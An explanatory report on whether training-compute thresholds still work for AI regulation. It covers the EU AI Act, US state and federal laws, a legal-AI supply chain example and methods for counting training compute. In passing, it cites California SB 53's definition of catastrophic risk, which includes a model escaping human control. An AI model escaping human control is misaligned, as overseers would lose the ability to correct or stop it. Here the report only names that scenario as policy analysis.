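# Whether compute thresholds still work for AI governance as value shifts between compute, data and applications

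## What a compute threshold is and what an AI product is made of

Lawmakers who regulate advanced AI need a way to decide which models or companies a law covers. It has to rest on something that developers can measure for their own models and officials can check. Several lawmakers use the amount of computation that went into training the model. A compute threshold is the amount above which a law presumes a model to be risky or imposes duties on its developer. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, while American texts, beginning with a 2023 executive order, set it at 10^26. Laws could instead use the number of people who use a model, its scores in tests for dangerous abilities, or the size of the company behind it.

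### The basic terms

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, counted under a stated rule. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which chip makers advertise in operations per second under nearly the same abbreviation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, a chip's rating corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip now some generations old, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second. A thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and longer in practice, because real training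 runs do not keep their chips at full speed.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, which are the very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. A foundation model is trained on broad data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks. A model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify its weights, even if its developer has not published the training data and code.

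The first large training run, called pre-training, uses broad data and gives the model its general knowledge. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

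Inference is running a trained model to answer a request, and inference compute is the computation this takes. A single answer needs far less computation than a training run, but a popular model answers so many requests that its total inference compute can eventually reach many times its training compute.

### A legal assistant and its suppliers

On 24 August 2026 Thomson Reuters (2026), the company behind the Westlaw legal database and the Reuters news agency, announced its own language model, Thomson. Lawyers use it through CoCounsel Legal, the company's AI assistant. Its first use there is in a feature that, according to Thomson Reuters, reviews up to 10,000 documents against up to 100 questions at once. The company made Thomson by further training Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

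*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, divides the supply of AI into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. A developer that rents its chips pays for the first two in a single bill, so it is simpler to combine them into one layer, chips and data centres, which leaves four.

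Nvidia designs the chips. Cloud companies buy them, house them in data centres and rent them out. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025) names Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as the three major providers. Thomson Reuters rented chips this way to train its model. *Thomson*, the model's technical report (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), describes a team that worked with several cloud providers, never had more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips at once, and moved its work between regions to follow available capacity. The final training run took three weeks and 87,842 chip-hours and cost less than $450,000, or roughly $5 per chip-hour. That money went to the cloud companies, which had already paid Nvidia for the chips. Cloud companies also rent out the chips that run a finished model for its users, so they earn from inference as well as training.

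Alibaba chose the data that went into Qwen, and Thomson Reuters had no control over it. For the further training, Thomson Reuters used its own archives: the legal material in Westlaw and Practical Law, the tax material in Checkpoint, and Reuters news. It already owned these, so it had no outside owner to pay. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) reports that hundreds of the company's lawyers and tax professionals helped decide what the model should learn, wrote many thousands of example answers, and then judged its output in blind comparisons with rival systems. Their pay is part of the project's total cost of roughly $40 million, which also covers engineers, computing and outside vendors. The final training run accounts for little more than one per cent of the total.

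At the model layer the supplier is Alibaba. It released Qwen3.5-397B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which, as VentureBeat's *Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B-A17 beats its larger trillion-parameter model* explains, permits commercial use, modification and redistribution without royalties. A company that downloads the weights and runs them on rented chips pays Alibaba nothing. Alibaba does charge for a version hosted on its own cloud, which The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5* lists at $0.40 per million tokens of input and $2.40 per million of output, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Customers can also switch to another supplier's model. Thomson Reuters told LawNext that it had replaced the open model it starts from close to half a dozen times as better ones appeared.

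The application is CoCounsel Legal, and the buyers are law firms and corporate legal departments. They pay for finished work, such as a table of answers, each traceable to a source document. Most will have little reason to care which model produced it. CoCounsel uses several models and sends each task to the one that suits it, and an administrator can switch the document-review feature from the Thomson model to another. Thomson Reuters has also begun talks with large firms about licensing the Thomson model directly, which would make it a seller at the model layer too.

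Harvey, a competing legal AI company, has built a similar product with different suppliers. Its *Tenet Research Preview* describes how it post-trained another open-weight model, Kimi K3, over two months on about 150 Nvidia B300 chips, with Fireworks as its engineering partner. The training data combined public legal data, synthetic data (material that a model generates) and examples from human experts, which Harvey produced with Mercor and other outside firms. Harvey therefore relies on contractors for a good part of its data, while Thomson Reuters uses its own archive and employees.

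Value capture is the share of revenue or profit that a layer keeps after paying its suppliers. When a law firm pays for CoCounsel, part of the money goes to cloud companies and part to the suppliers of the other models in the product. Alibaba receives nothing for its weights, and Thomson Reuters keeps the rest. One company can occupy several layers, as Thomson Reuters does with data, model and application. Its accounts do not have to show which layer earned the money, which will make it hard to attach a legal rule to the layer where the profits are.

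### The trigger and the duties that follow

A trigger is the measurable fact that brings a model or company under a rule, and the duties are what the developer must then do. Under the EU's AI Act, the trigger is a set number of operations. The developer of a model that exceeds that number must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A legislature could keep these duties and use a different trigger, or keep the trigger and impose only one duty, such as filing a notice.

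Debates about compute thresholds often confuse the trigger with the duty it imposes. Evidence that compute predicts danger poorly is a criticism of the trigger, and how serious that criticism is depends on the duty. If the developer only has to file a notice, wrongly including a harmless model means an afternoon of paperwork. If the law forbids release until the developer has installed expensive safeguards, the same mistake is serious. Heim and Koessler base their case for thresholds on this difference. They consider compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, but defend it as a cheap first filter for picking out the models that deserve closer scrutiny. They think evaluations and risk assessments should then determine which safeguards a developer needs. They would allow some precautionary measures to be based on compute alone, provided that developers can drop them later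 if they prove unnecessary.

A training compute threshold applies to an individual model, whereas an entity-based trigger applies to a company because of its size, revenue or research spending, whatever model it is working on. An entity-based rule might well cover Thomson Reuters, a large listed company, even if none of its models came near a compute threshold.

### Economic value, capability and risk

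Economic value is what buyers will pay for. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defines capability as a model's ability to complete concrete tasks and solve problems in the real world. It distinguishes this from performance in the narrow technical sense, which is the error rate of a model's predictions on test data. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm. It depends partly on capability, but also on who has the model, how many people rely on it and what safeguards surround it.

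These three can change independently. Qwen3.5-397B is capable enough to serve as the base of a commercial legal product, yet its weights are free. Capability also varies by task. Chen and colleagues report that the further training raised Qwen's score on a test of long legal tasks from 70.6 to 85.7 per cent, while its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. That is a clear gain in value for a law firm, but an official worried about automated hacking would care more about the coding score.

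Risk can also be high when compute and revenue are both low. The standard example is MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for drug discovery. When researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents and new compounds predicted to be at least as toxic. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* uses the case to show that smaller models trained on biology or chemistry can be dangerous, and acknowledges that in some fields so little compute is needed that a threshold would not be a practical restriction. Conversely, a contract-review feature could earn a lot of money while adding almost nothing to the chance of a large-scale disaster.

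### Why the question has come up

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of how AI rules might apply to models in use, finds that every existing threshold regime bases its obligations on training compute and that none attaches an obligation to inference. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that compute-based rules are well suited to the developers of the largest models but give officials fewer ways to regulate smaller models that others download and adapt.

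In Thomson, Chen and colleagues count the training they added to Alibaba's Qwen at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/22 of the EU's threshold, and conclude that the model falls outside the stricter tier of the Act. Their count excludes the computation Alibaba used to train Qwen. The finished model's abilities come from both Alibaba's training and Thomson Reuters's, and a lawyer using CoCounsel cannot tell which abilities came from which company.

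Training compute was never the only source of capability, and developers now have several ways to make a model more capable without a larger training run. They can start from someone else's open weights, buy or commission better data, distil a stronger model, or let a finished model use more computation on each answer. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning the capability that a given amount of compute yields, also rises as methods improve, so the same number of operations produces more capability each year. The money may go elsewhere, to the owners of chips, archives or customer relationships.

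Profits can move from models to applications without changing which models are dangerous. If that happens, a compute threshold in a law meant to prevent large-scale harm will work as well as it did before. The fact that applications earn the profits is therefore not a reason for such a law to regulate them, though it may be a reason for a competition authority to do so, since its concern is market power. The threshold would work less well if capability came to depend less on training compute, so that a model trained with little compute could do what once took a great deal. That could happen even if every company's share of the profits stayed the same.

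## What a legal trigger has to do, and the lines now in force

A legal trigger determines which developers owe duties, and officials have to apply it before anyone has studied the models closely. Heim and Koessler name six features of training compute that suit it to this job. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also names six, and the two lists overlap almost completely. Both works use their lists to defend compute, but the same features can be used to judge any trigger, including revenue, user numbers or test scores. A good trigger tracks risk and spares firms that pose little of it. Developers can measure it and know the result before harm can occur, and outsiders can check it. A developer cannot avoid it without ending up with a weaker model.

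### The six tests

Compute tracks risk indirectly. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting test data. Researchers have measured this relationship many times and call the resulting curves scaling laws. Lower loss tends to come with greater capability, which tends to bring greater risk because a stronger model gives more help to someone who misuses it and because more people come to rely on it.

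Heim and Koessler concede that every link is loose. On some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, though for some of those tasks the usual pattern returned with further scaling. Capabilities can also seem to jump while loss falls smoothly. Risk depends heavily on facts outside the model, such as whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to cause harm, and how well institutions cope with an attack. The looseness compounds from one link to the next. If, for illustration, each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, a simple linear model would give a correlation between compute and risk of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

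Training compute is easier to measure than data quality, which has many dimensions, or performance on benchmarks, which go out of date. A developer can calculate it as a single number from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from records of hardware use. There is no standard counting method, and the choice of method is disputed, but Heim and Koessler think the finer details matter little because the compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a factor of two between methods equals only six months of growth. That difference matters little for tracking the industry as a whole, but it can decide whether a company whose model is near the threshold has any legal duties.

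Timing matters because some precautions are needed during training. For example, a developer should protect the weights from theft while it is still producing them. Companies can estimate the compute for a large training run before they begin, because mistakes are expensive and they plan such runs in detail. Tests of dangerous abilities need a model to test, and user counts exist only after release, so neither can trigger a duty that must start on the first day of training.

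Outsiders can check a developer's compute figure without seeing the model's design or training data. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and it can compare those records with the total the developer declared. Testing a model's capabilities requires much closer access. The compute check is weaker for a developer that owns its data centres, because no separate company holds the records.

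A developer that wants to stay under a compute threshold can always train with less compute. If its design and training method stay the same, it will get a less capable model, and usually a less risky one. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate, since a developer may be able to lower it without making the model much worse. Rising algorithmic efficiency weakens this advantage of compute thresholds, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler class such gains as natural progress, not evasion. That distinction is fair to developers, but it doesn't help a regulator much, because a model with dangerous abilities falls below the threshold in either case.

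A compute threshold spares small firms because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26. They assume an optimistic price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 and exclude staff and all computing beyond the main run. Few universities or young companies can spend that much. This protection weakens over time, however, because the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled roughly every 2.1 years. If that trend continued, the $70 million run would cost about $35 million after two years and about $17 million after four, and more firms would cross the same threshold.

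Compute therefore does best on measurement, timing and outside checks, and worst on tracking risk, which matters most. Capability evaluations are roughly the opposite.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler propose compute as an inexpensive first filter, followed by evaluations, as part of a wider scheme for matching triggers to duties. They divide a lawmaker's work into five decisions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric picks out those models, where to set the threshold, and what to require above it. A crude metric should trigger only light duties, while a precise one can justify burdensome and lasting ones. Stricter duties also call for a higher threshold, so that fewer developers are covered by mistake.

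Regulators in other fields already use simple numbers as first filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out the full assessment only if it does. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union count as very large and must assess the systemic risks they create. Officials use that threshold to decide where to start, not as proof that a platform is dangerous.

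The argument covers only a small part of AI law. Discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model, so Heim and Koessler want rules on that use, whatever the model's size. Copyright and privacy problems can arise with any general-purpose model. Ordinary liability and criminal law should apply regardless of compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise treats the threshold as a filter and says it needs a mechanism for updates. It also suggests that, without a new statute, a court could treat a very large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen harm.

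Some companies that such a rule would cover have supported it. According to the article, Microsoft suggested in May 2023 that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today", and OpenAI's leaders proposed a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute.

### Hooker's objection

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker disputed the case for compute thresholds in 2024. As Heim and Koessler describe her paper, she questions whether training compute is a sound proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. On this view, the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and will change, so a threshold written into law won't stay useful for long.

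They answer that she identifies real challenges but lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and describes the existing regulations inaccurately. They read both the American order of 2023 and the EU's AI Act as using compute thresholds mostly to trigger reporting and testing, for which an imperfect proxy is adequate. They also expect any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, leaving regulators time to adjust.

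The reply works well when a harmless model crosses the line, because its developer evaluates it, finds little risk and can drop the precautions. But the law requires no evaluation of a dangerous model that stays below the line, so the second stage cannot correct the first stage's mistake. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous, and they leave those partly to other rules. Hooker's warning about obsolescence therefore still applies even if compute is only a filter. How serious it is depends on how many highly capable models fall below the line, which is an empirical question. Heim and Koessler also acknowledge that their case would be weaker if pre-training became less important to what a finished model can do.

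### From a revoked order to three state laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take legal effect. It required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, report how they protected its weights, and share the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set the threshold at 10^23. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but later American laws and bills kept the 10^26 figure.

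The EU's line is ten times lower. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, roughly the risk of harm on a scale that affects the Union as a whole. When a developer notifies the European Commission, it can rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the line on other grounds, including its number of users. Guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 treat a lower figure, 10^23 operations, as an indication that a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video. General-purpose status brings lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy.

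The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine companies up to three per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and refusing a request for information is itself grounds for a fine.

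In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which originally set a threshold of 10^26 operations and was later amended to also require that the compute cost more than $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, keeps the 10^26 threshold and drops the cost condition. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained a model with that much compute or has started a training run intending to use that much, so its duties can begin before the total reaches the threshold. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident in which a model contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model's escape from human control.

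New York's law changed after the governor signed it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original Responsible AI Safety and Education Act combined the 10^26 line with compute costs above $100 million. Governor Hochul signed that version in December 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it lacked "adequate specificity" and had already agreed changes with the legislature. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the whole article, and the new definitions match California's almost word for word. Older summaries of the Act still include the cost condition, which no longer applies.

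The amended Act goes further than California's law in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the new state office's running costs. Accredited New York colleges are exempt when they do academic research.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315. DLA Piper (2026) describes the law as very similar in scope and substance to the other two state laws, with audits as the main exception. Large developers must hire an independent outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). They must keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI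 Safety Law*, 2026).

### Two federal proposals

On 4 June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* for comment. This broad discussion draft also covers subjects such as workforce training and cybersecurity. On 23 July they introduced part of it as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act*. Both texts use a threshold of 10^26 operations, but they differ on which companies they would cover.

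The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). No state law in this group contains such a power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Compute would determine only which developers the power covers, and the order itself would depend on evidence about the particular model, much as Heim and Koessler recommend.

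The bill would also bar states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to House committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor. Developers have to plan for the state laws until Congress acts.

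| Instrument | Compute line | Second condition | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological sequence models | None | Notify the government, report on security of weights, share red-team results | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25, a rebuttable presumption | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | In force; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
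| EU guidelines, general-purpose status | 10^23, an indication | Model can generate language, images or video | Technical documentation, copyright policy | In use since 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, for heavier duties | All: transparency and incident reports. Large: published safety framework and risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
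| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Same as California | As in California, with 72-hour incident reports. Large: ownership filing and fees | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as California | As in New York. Large: annual outside audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million for any duty, above $500 million for heavier ones | All: transparency and incident reports. Large: safety framework and an outside audit every six months | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
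| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion (large); above $5 billion and at least $10 billion (very large) | All: transparency and incident reports. Large: safety framework, annual audit, registration. Very large: continuing assessment by a licensed verifier | Pending in the House |

### Whom the second condition releases

In the three state laws, a developer owes the heavier duties only if it exceeds both the compute and revenue thresholds. Thomson Reuters has annual revenue in the billions of dollars, but the training it added to Qwen used less than 0.5% of 10^26 operations, so that work does not make it a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. An AI company that trained a model above the compute threshold but earned $300 million last year would owe only the basic duties. In California, it would have to publish a basic transparency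 report and report serious incidents, but not write a safety framework or publish its risk assessments. In New York, it would not face the Act's civil penalties even if it broke the basic rules, because those penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers.

The revenue condition protects smaller firms as the falling price of compute brings more of them over the compute threshold. But it makes the trigger somewhat worse at meeting the first test, because revenue doesn't measure what a model can do. A well-funded laboratory with no product yet could train the most capable model in the world and remain in the lighter tier. In their findings, recorded in AGORA, California's legislators say they aim to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledge that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks that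 call for further legislation.

All three state laws count affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot avoid the heavier tier by moving its AI work into a subsidiary. They use the previous calendar year's figure, so a developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2027 does not count as large until January 2028, and by then it may have released several models.

The cost condition that New York dropped would have worked differently, because it depended on the model rather than the company. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the condition would have raised the effective line by around 40 per cent. Once the price of compute had halved, the same sum would have bought almost 3 × 10^26. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed cost condition therefore raises the line every year without anyone deciding to raise it.

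The June draft in Congress goes furthest in exempting small companies. Unlike the state laws, the draft counts a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue is above $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A laboratory with no sales would have no duties, however large its model. The FRONTIER Act removes that exemption. The bill applies its basic duties to anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties depend on AI spending as well as revenue.

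Adding spending changes who bears the heavier duties. The company with $300 million in revenue would move up to the large tier if it had spent $2 billion on AI development over three years. A retailer with $20 billion in annual revenue that trained one very large model and spent $500 million on AI over the same period would count as large in California but owe only the basic duties under the federal bill. Spending is a better guide than revenue to how serious a company's AI work is, but harder to measure. Revenue is usually already in a company's accounts, while the bill counts money "attributable to" AI development, training, security and evaluation, so a company would have to decide how much of its engineers' pay and its chip purchases belongs in the total.

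The EU has no revenue condition for systemic-risk duties. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a company could cross the threshold of 10^25 operations for about $7 million in chip rental and owe the full set of duties before making a sale. To escape them, it would have to persuade the Commission that its model does not pose systemic risk, and being small would not be enough.

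## Counting a model's training compute

Developers can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both methods. A developer may use either, or another of its own, if it believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. California's SB 53 prescribes no method in its definition of a covered model. Under both the EU and California rules, the developer must also decide which computation to count, and for a model near a threshold that decision can matter more than the method.

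### From parameters and tokens

For a standard language model, the calculation is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. A token counts each time the model processes it. One of the Commission's examples is a model that processed 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. When a model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. During training, the computer then works backwards through the model, calculating how the error depends on each parameter so that it can adjust them. It also calculates how the error depends on each incoming number, which it needs to continue back to earlier parts of the model. Each of these calculations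 takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes four operations and the whole cycle takes six. Adjusting the parameters takes further arithmetic, but the formula ignores it because it happens only once for a large batch of tokens.

The formula also omits the work of comparing each token with the others in the text, which grows with the text's length. For the formula, the Commission cites a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues. They treat this work as negligible if the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent one token) is well above one twelfth of the text's length in tokens. For a model 8,000 numbers wide that trains on texts of 96,000 tokens, the omitted work equals everything the formula counts, so the true total is double. The Commission's footnote compares the text's length with the number of parameters instead of the width.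 Any model with billions of parameters passes that test, so a developer that trains on long documents should use the original condition.

Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of the parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. P should include only the parameters used for a given token, called the active parameters, because the others aren't used in any operations for that token. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but gives the formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

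### From chips and hours

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute can be estimated as N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the running time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the average fraction of that peak the chips achieved. The European Commission applies this formula to an image model that used 200,000 hours of Nvidia A100 chip time. With a peak of 300 trillion operations per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, the total is about 10^23 operations.

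Chip count, running time and peak speed come from invoices and data sheets. Utilisation is harder to determine, because chips lose time waiting for data, exchanging results and recovering from faults. An error in utilisation causes a proportional error in the total, so a developer that assumes 50 per cent when the actual figure is 35 overstates its compute by more than 40 per cent.

Numerical precision can cause a larger error. Recent chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts operations the same at any precision. The peak speed and the utilisation figure must therefore refer to the same precision. A developer that measures utilisation against the 16-bit peak and then multiplies by the 8-bit peak will count about twice as many operations as it performed.

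Some developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the chips' work from six to eight operations per parameter per token. The Commission excludes this repeated work, so a developer that calculates its total from the chips' activity has to subtract it.

### Two models from 2024

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 are old models by now, but their developers published the necessary figures. Llama is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

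6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta's own paper gives the same total, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 38 per cent of the 10^26 threshold in American laws.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is above the 10^23 at which the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose, but it is a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about 3 per cent of the American threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is eighteen times the correct figure and well over the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

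DeepSeek's technical report also gives the chip hours needed to check the total by the other method. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market with the same 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At full speed, the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations in that time. The total from parameters and tokens is 35 per cent of that, a plausible utilisation for a large run. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and utilisation would be about 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak. The two sets of published figures are consistent, but the chip hours alone could not have established the total, because utilisation was unknown.

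Both models came out before the EU's duties began to apply. According to the European Commission, providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Which computation belongs in the total

For both models, pre-training accounts for nearly all the compute. DeepSeek reported about 5,000 chip hours of post-training for V3, or 0.2 per cent of the total. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. The rules for counting other compute therefore made little difference to the total at that time.

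Reinforcement learning can add substantially to a model's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a fifth as much compute on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a reasoning model it built from V3, as on V3's pre-training, bringing the total to roughly 3.9 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI also found that compute for this kind of training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. It could soon make up most of the total, which a count of pre-training alone would miss.

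Reinforcement learning is also harder to count, because the model generates attempts before it is trained on them. Generating a token needs only the forward pass, which takes two operations per active parameter, while training on a token takes six. Generation is therefore a quarter of the compute if the developer trains the model on every token it generates, and more than half if the developer uses one token in four and discards the rest.

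The Commission's guidelines define training compute in two ways. To decide whether a model exceeds 10^25, a developer adds up all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, which would include the computation used to write the attempts. For models without systemic risk, the developer counts only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". The narrower definition arguably excludes attempts that the developer discarded, but the Commission does not settle the point.

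Synthetic data raises a similar problem. If the data is not publicly accessible, the European Commission counts the computation used to generate it, including the computation for any data the developer discarded. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100. The Commission does not count the computation behind public synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text. According to Epoch AI, generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 per cent of its pre-training compute budget, though phi-4 is an extreme case. Biden's executive order did not count synthetic data, and neither do Epoch AI's own estimates, so a total from Epoch AI's database may be lower than the total a developer must count under the Commission's method.

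The EU total mostly excludes failed runs. The Commission leaves out experiments that improve a model only through what the staff learn from them, and failed attempts to generate synthetic data if the developer discards the results. If training crashes and resumes from saved weights, the work up to the save counts because it is part of the finished model. The work between the save and the crash contributed nothing to that model, so by the same reasoning it should not count, although the chip hours will include it.

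A developer can also combine the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. The Commission then adds up the compute used to train all of them. Two models trained separately with 6 × 10^24 operations each are both under the EU's threshold, but merging them brings the total to 1.2 × 10^25, which is over it. If both started from the same pre-trained model, the developer would presumably count that shared training once, but the guidelines do not say so.

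The Commission leaves out safety tests and other evaluations, and the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. It also leaves out the training of a larger model that a developer distils into a smaller one.

SB 53's definition, as quoted by the California Department of Technology, counts the compute used for the first training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant changes the developer makes later. It includes both integer and floating-point operations, so switching to integer arithmetic does not lower the total. It does not mention synthetic data, abandoned runs, merged weights or reward models. The department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition, and the legislature told the department to aim for simple tests that outsiders can verify.

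### One model on both sides of a line

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, of which 1 trillion are synthetic. The developer selected the synthetic tokens from 3 trillion that another model, with 200 billion active parameters, generated for this purpose.

| Stage | Calculation | Operations | EU count for systemic risk | SB 53 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
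| Pre-training | 6 × 150 billion × 10 trillion | 9.0 × 10^24 | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | From training logs | 0.5 × 10^24 | Included | Included |
| Synthetic text, used | 2 × 200 billion × 1 trillion | 0.4 × 10^24 | Included unless public | Not mentioned |
| Synthetic text, discarded | 2 × 200 billion × 2 trillion | 0.8 × 10^24 | Included unless public | Not mentioned |
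| Reward model training | From training logs | 0.3 × 10^24 | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Abandoned experiments | From training logs | 1.0 × 10^24 | Excluded | Not mentioned |

Pre-training and post-training together come to 9.5 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold. Under the Commission's rules the total is 1.07 × 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission. Without the discarded text, the total would be 9.9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. If the developer published all the synthetic text, the count would fall to 9.5 × 10^24, although the model would be the same.

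The same problem arises in California at ten times the scale. The stages that SB 53 names would total 9.5 × 10^25, below the state's threshold, but adding the synthetic text would raise the total to 1.07 × 10^26, above it. A developer could defend either reading until a court or the legislature settles it.

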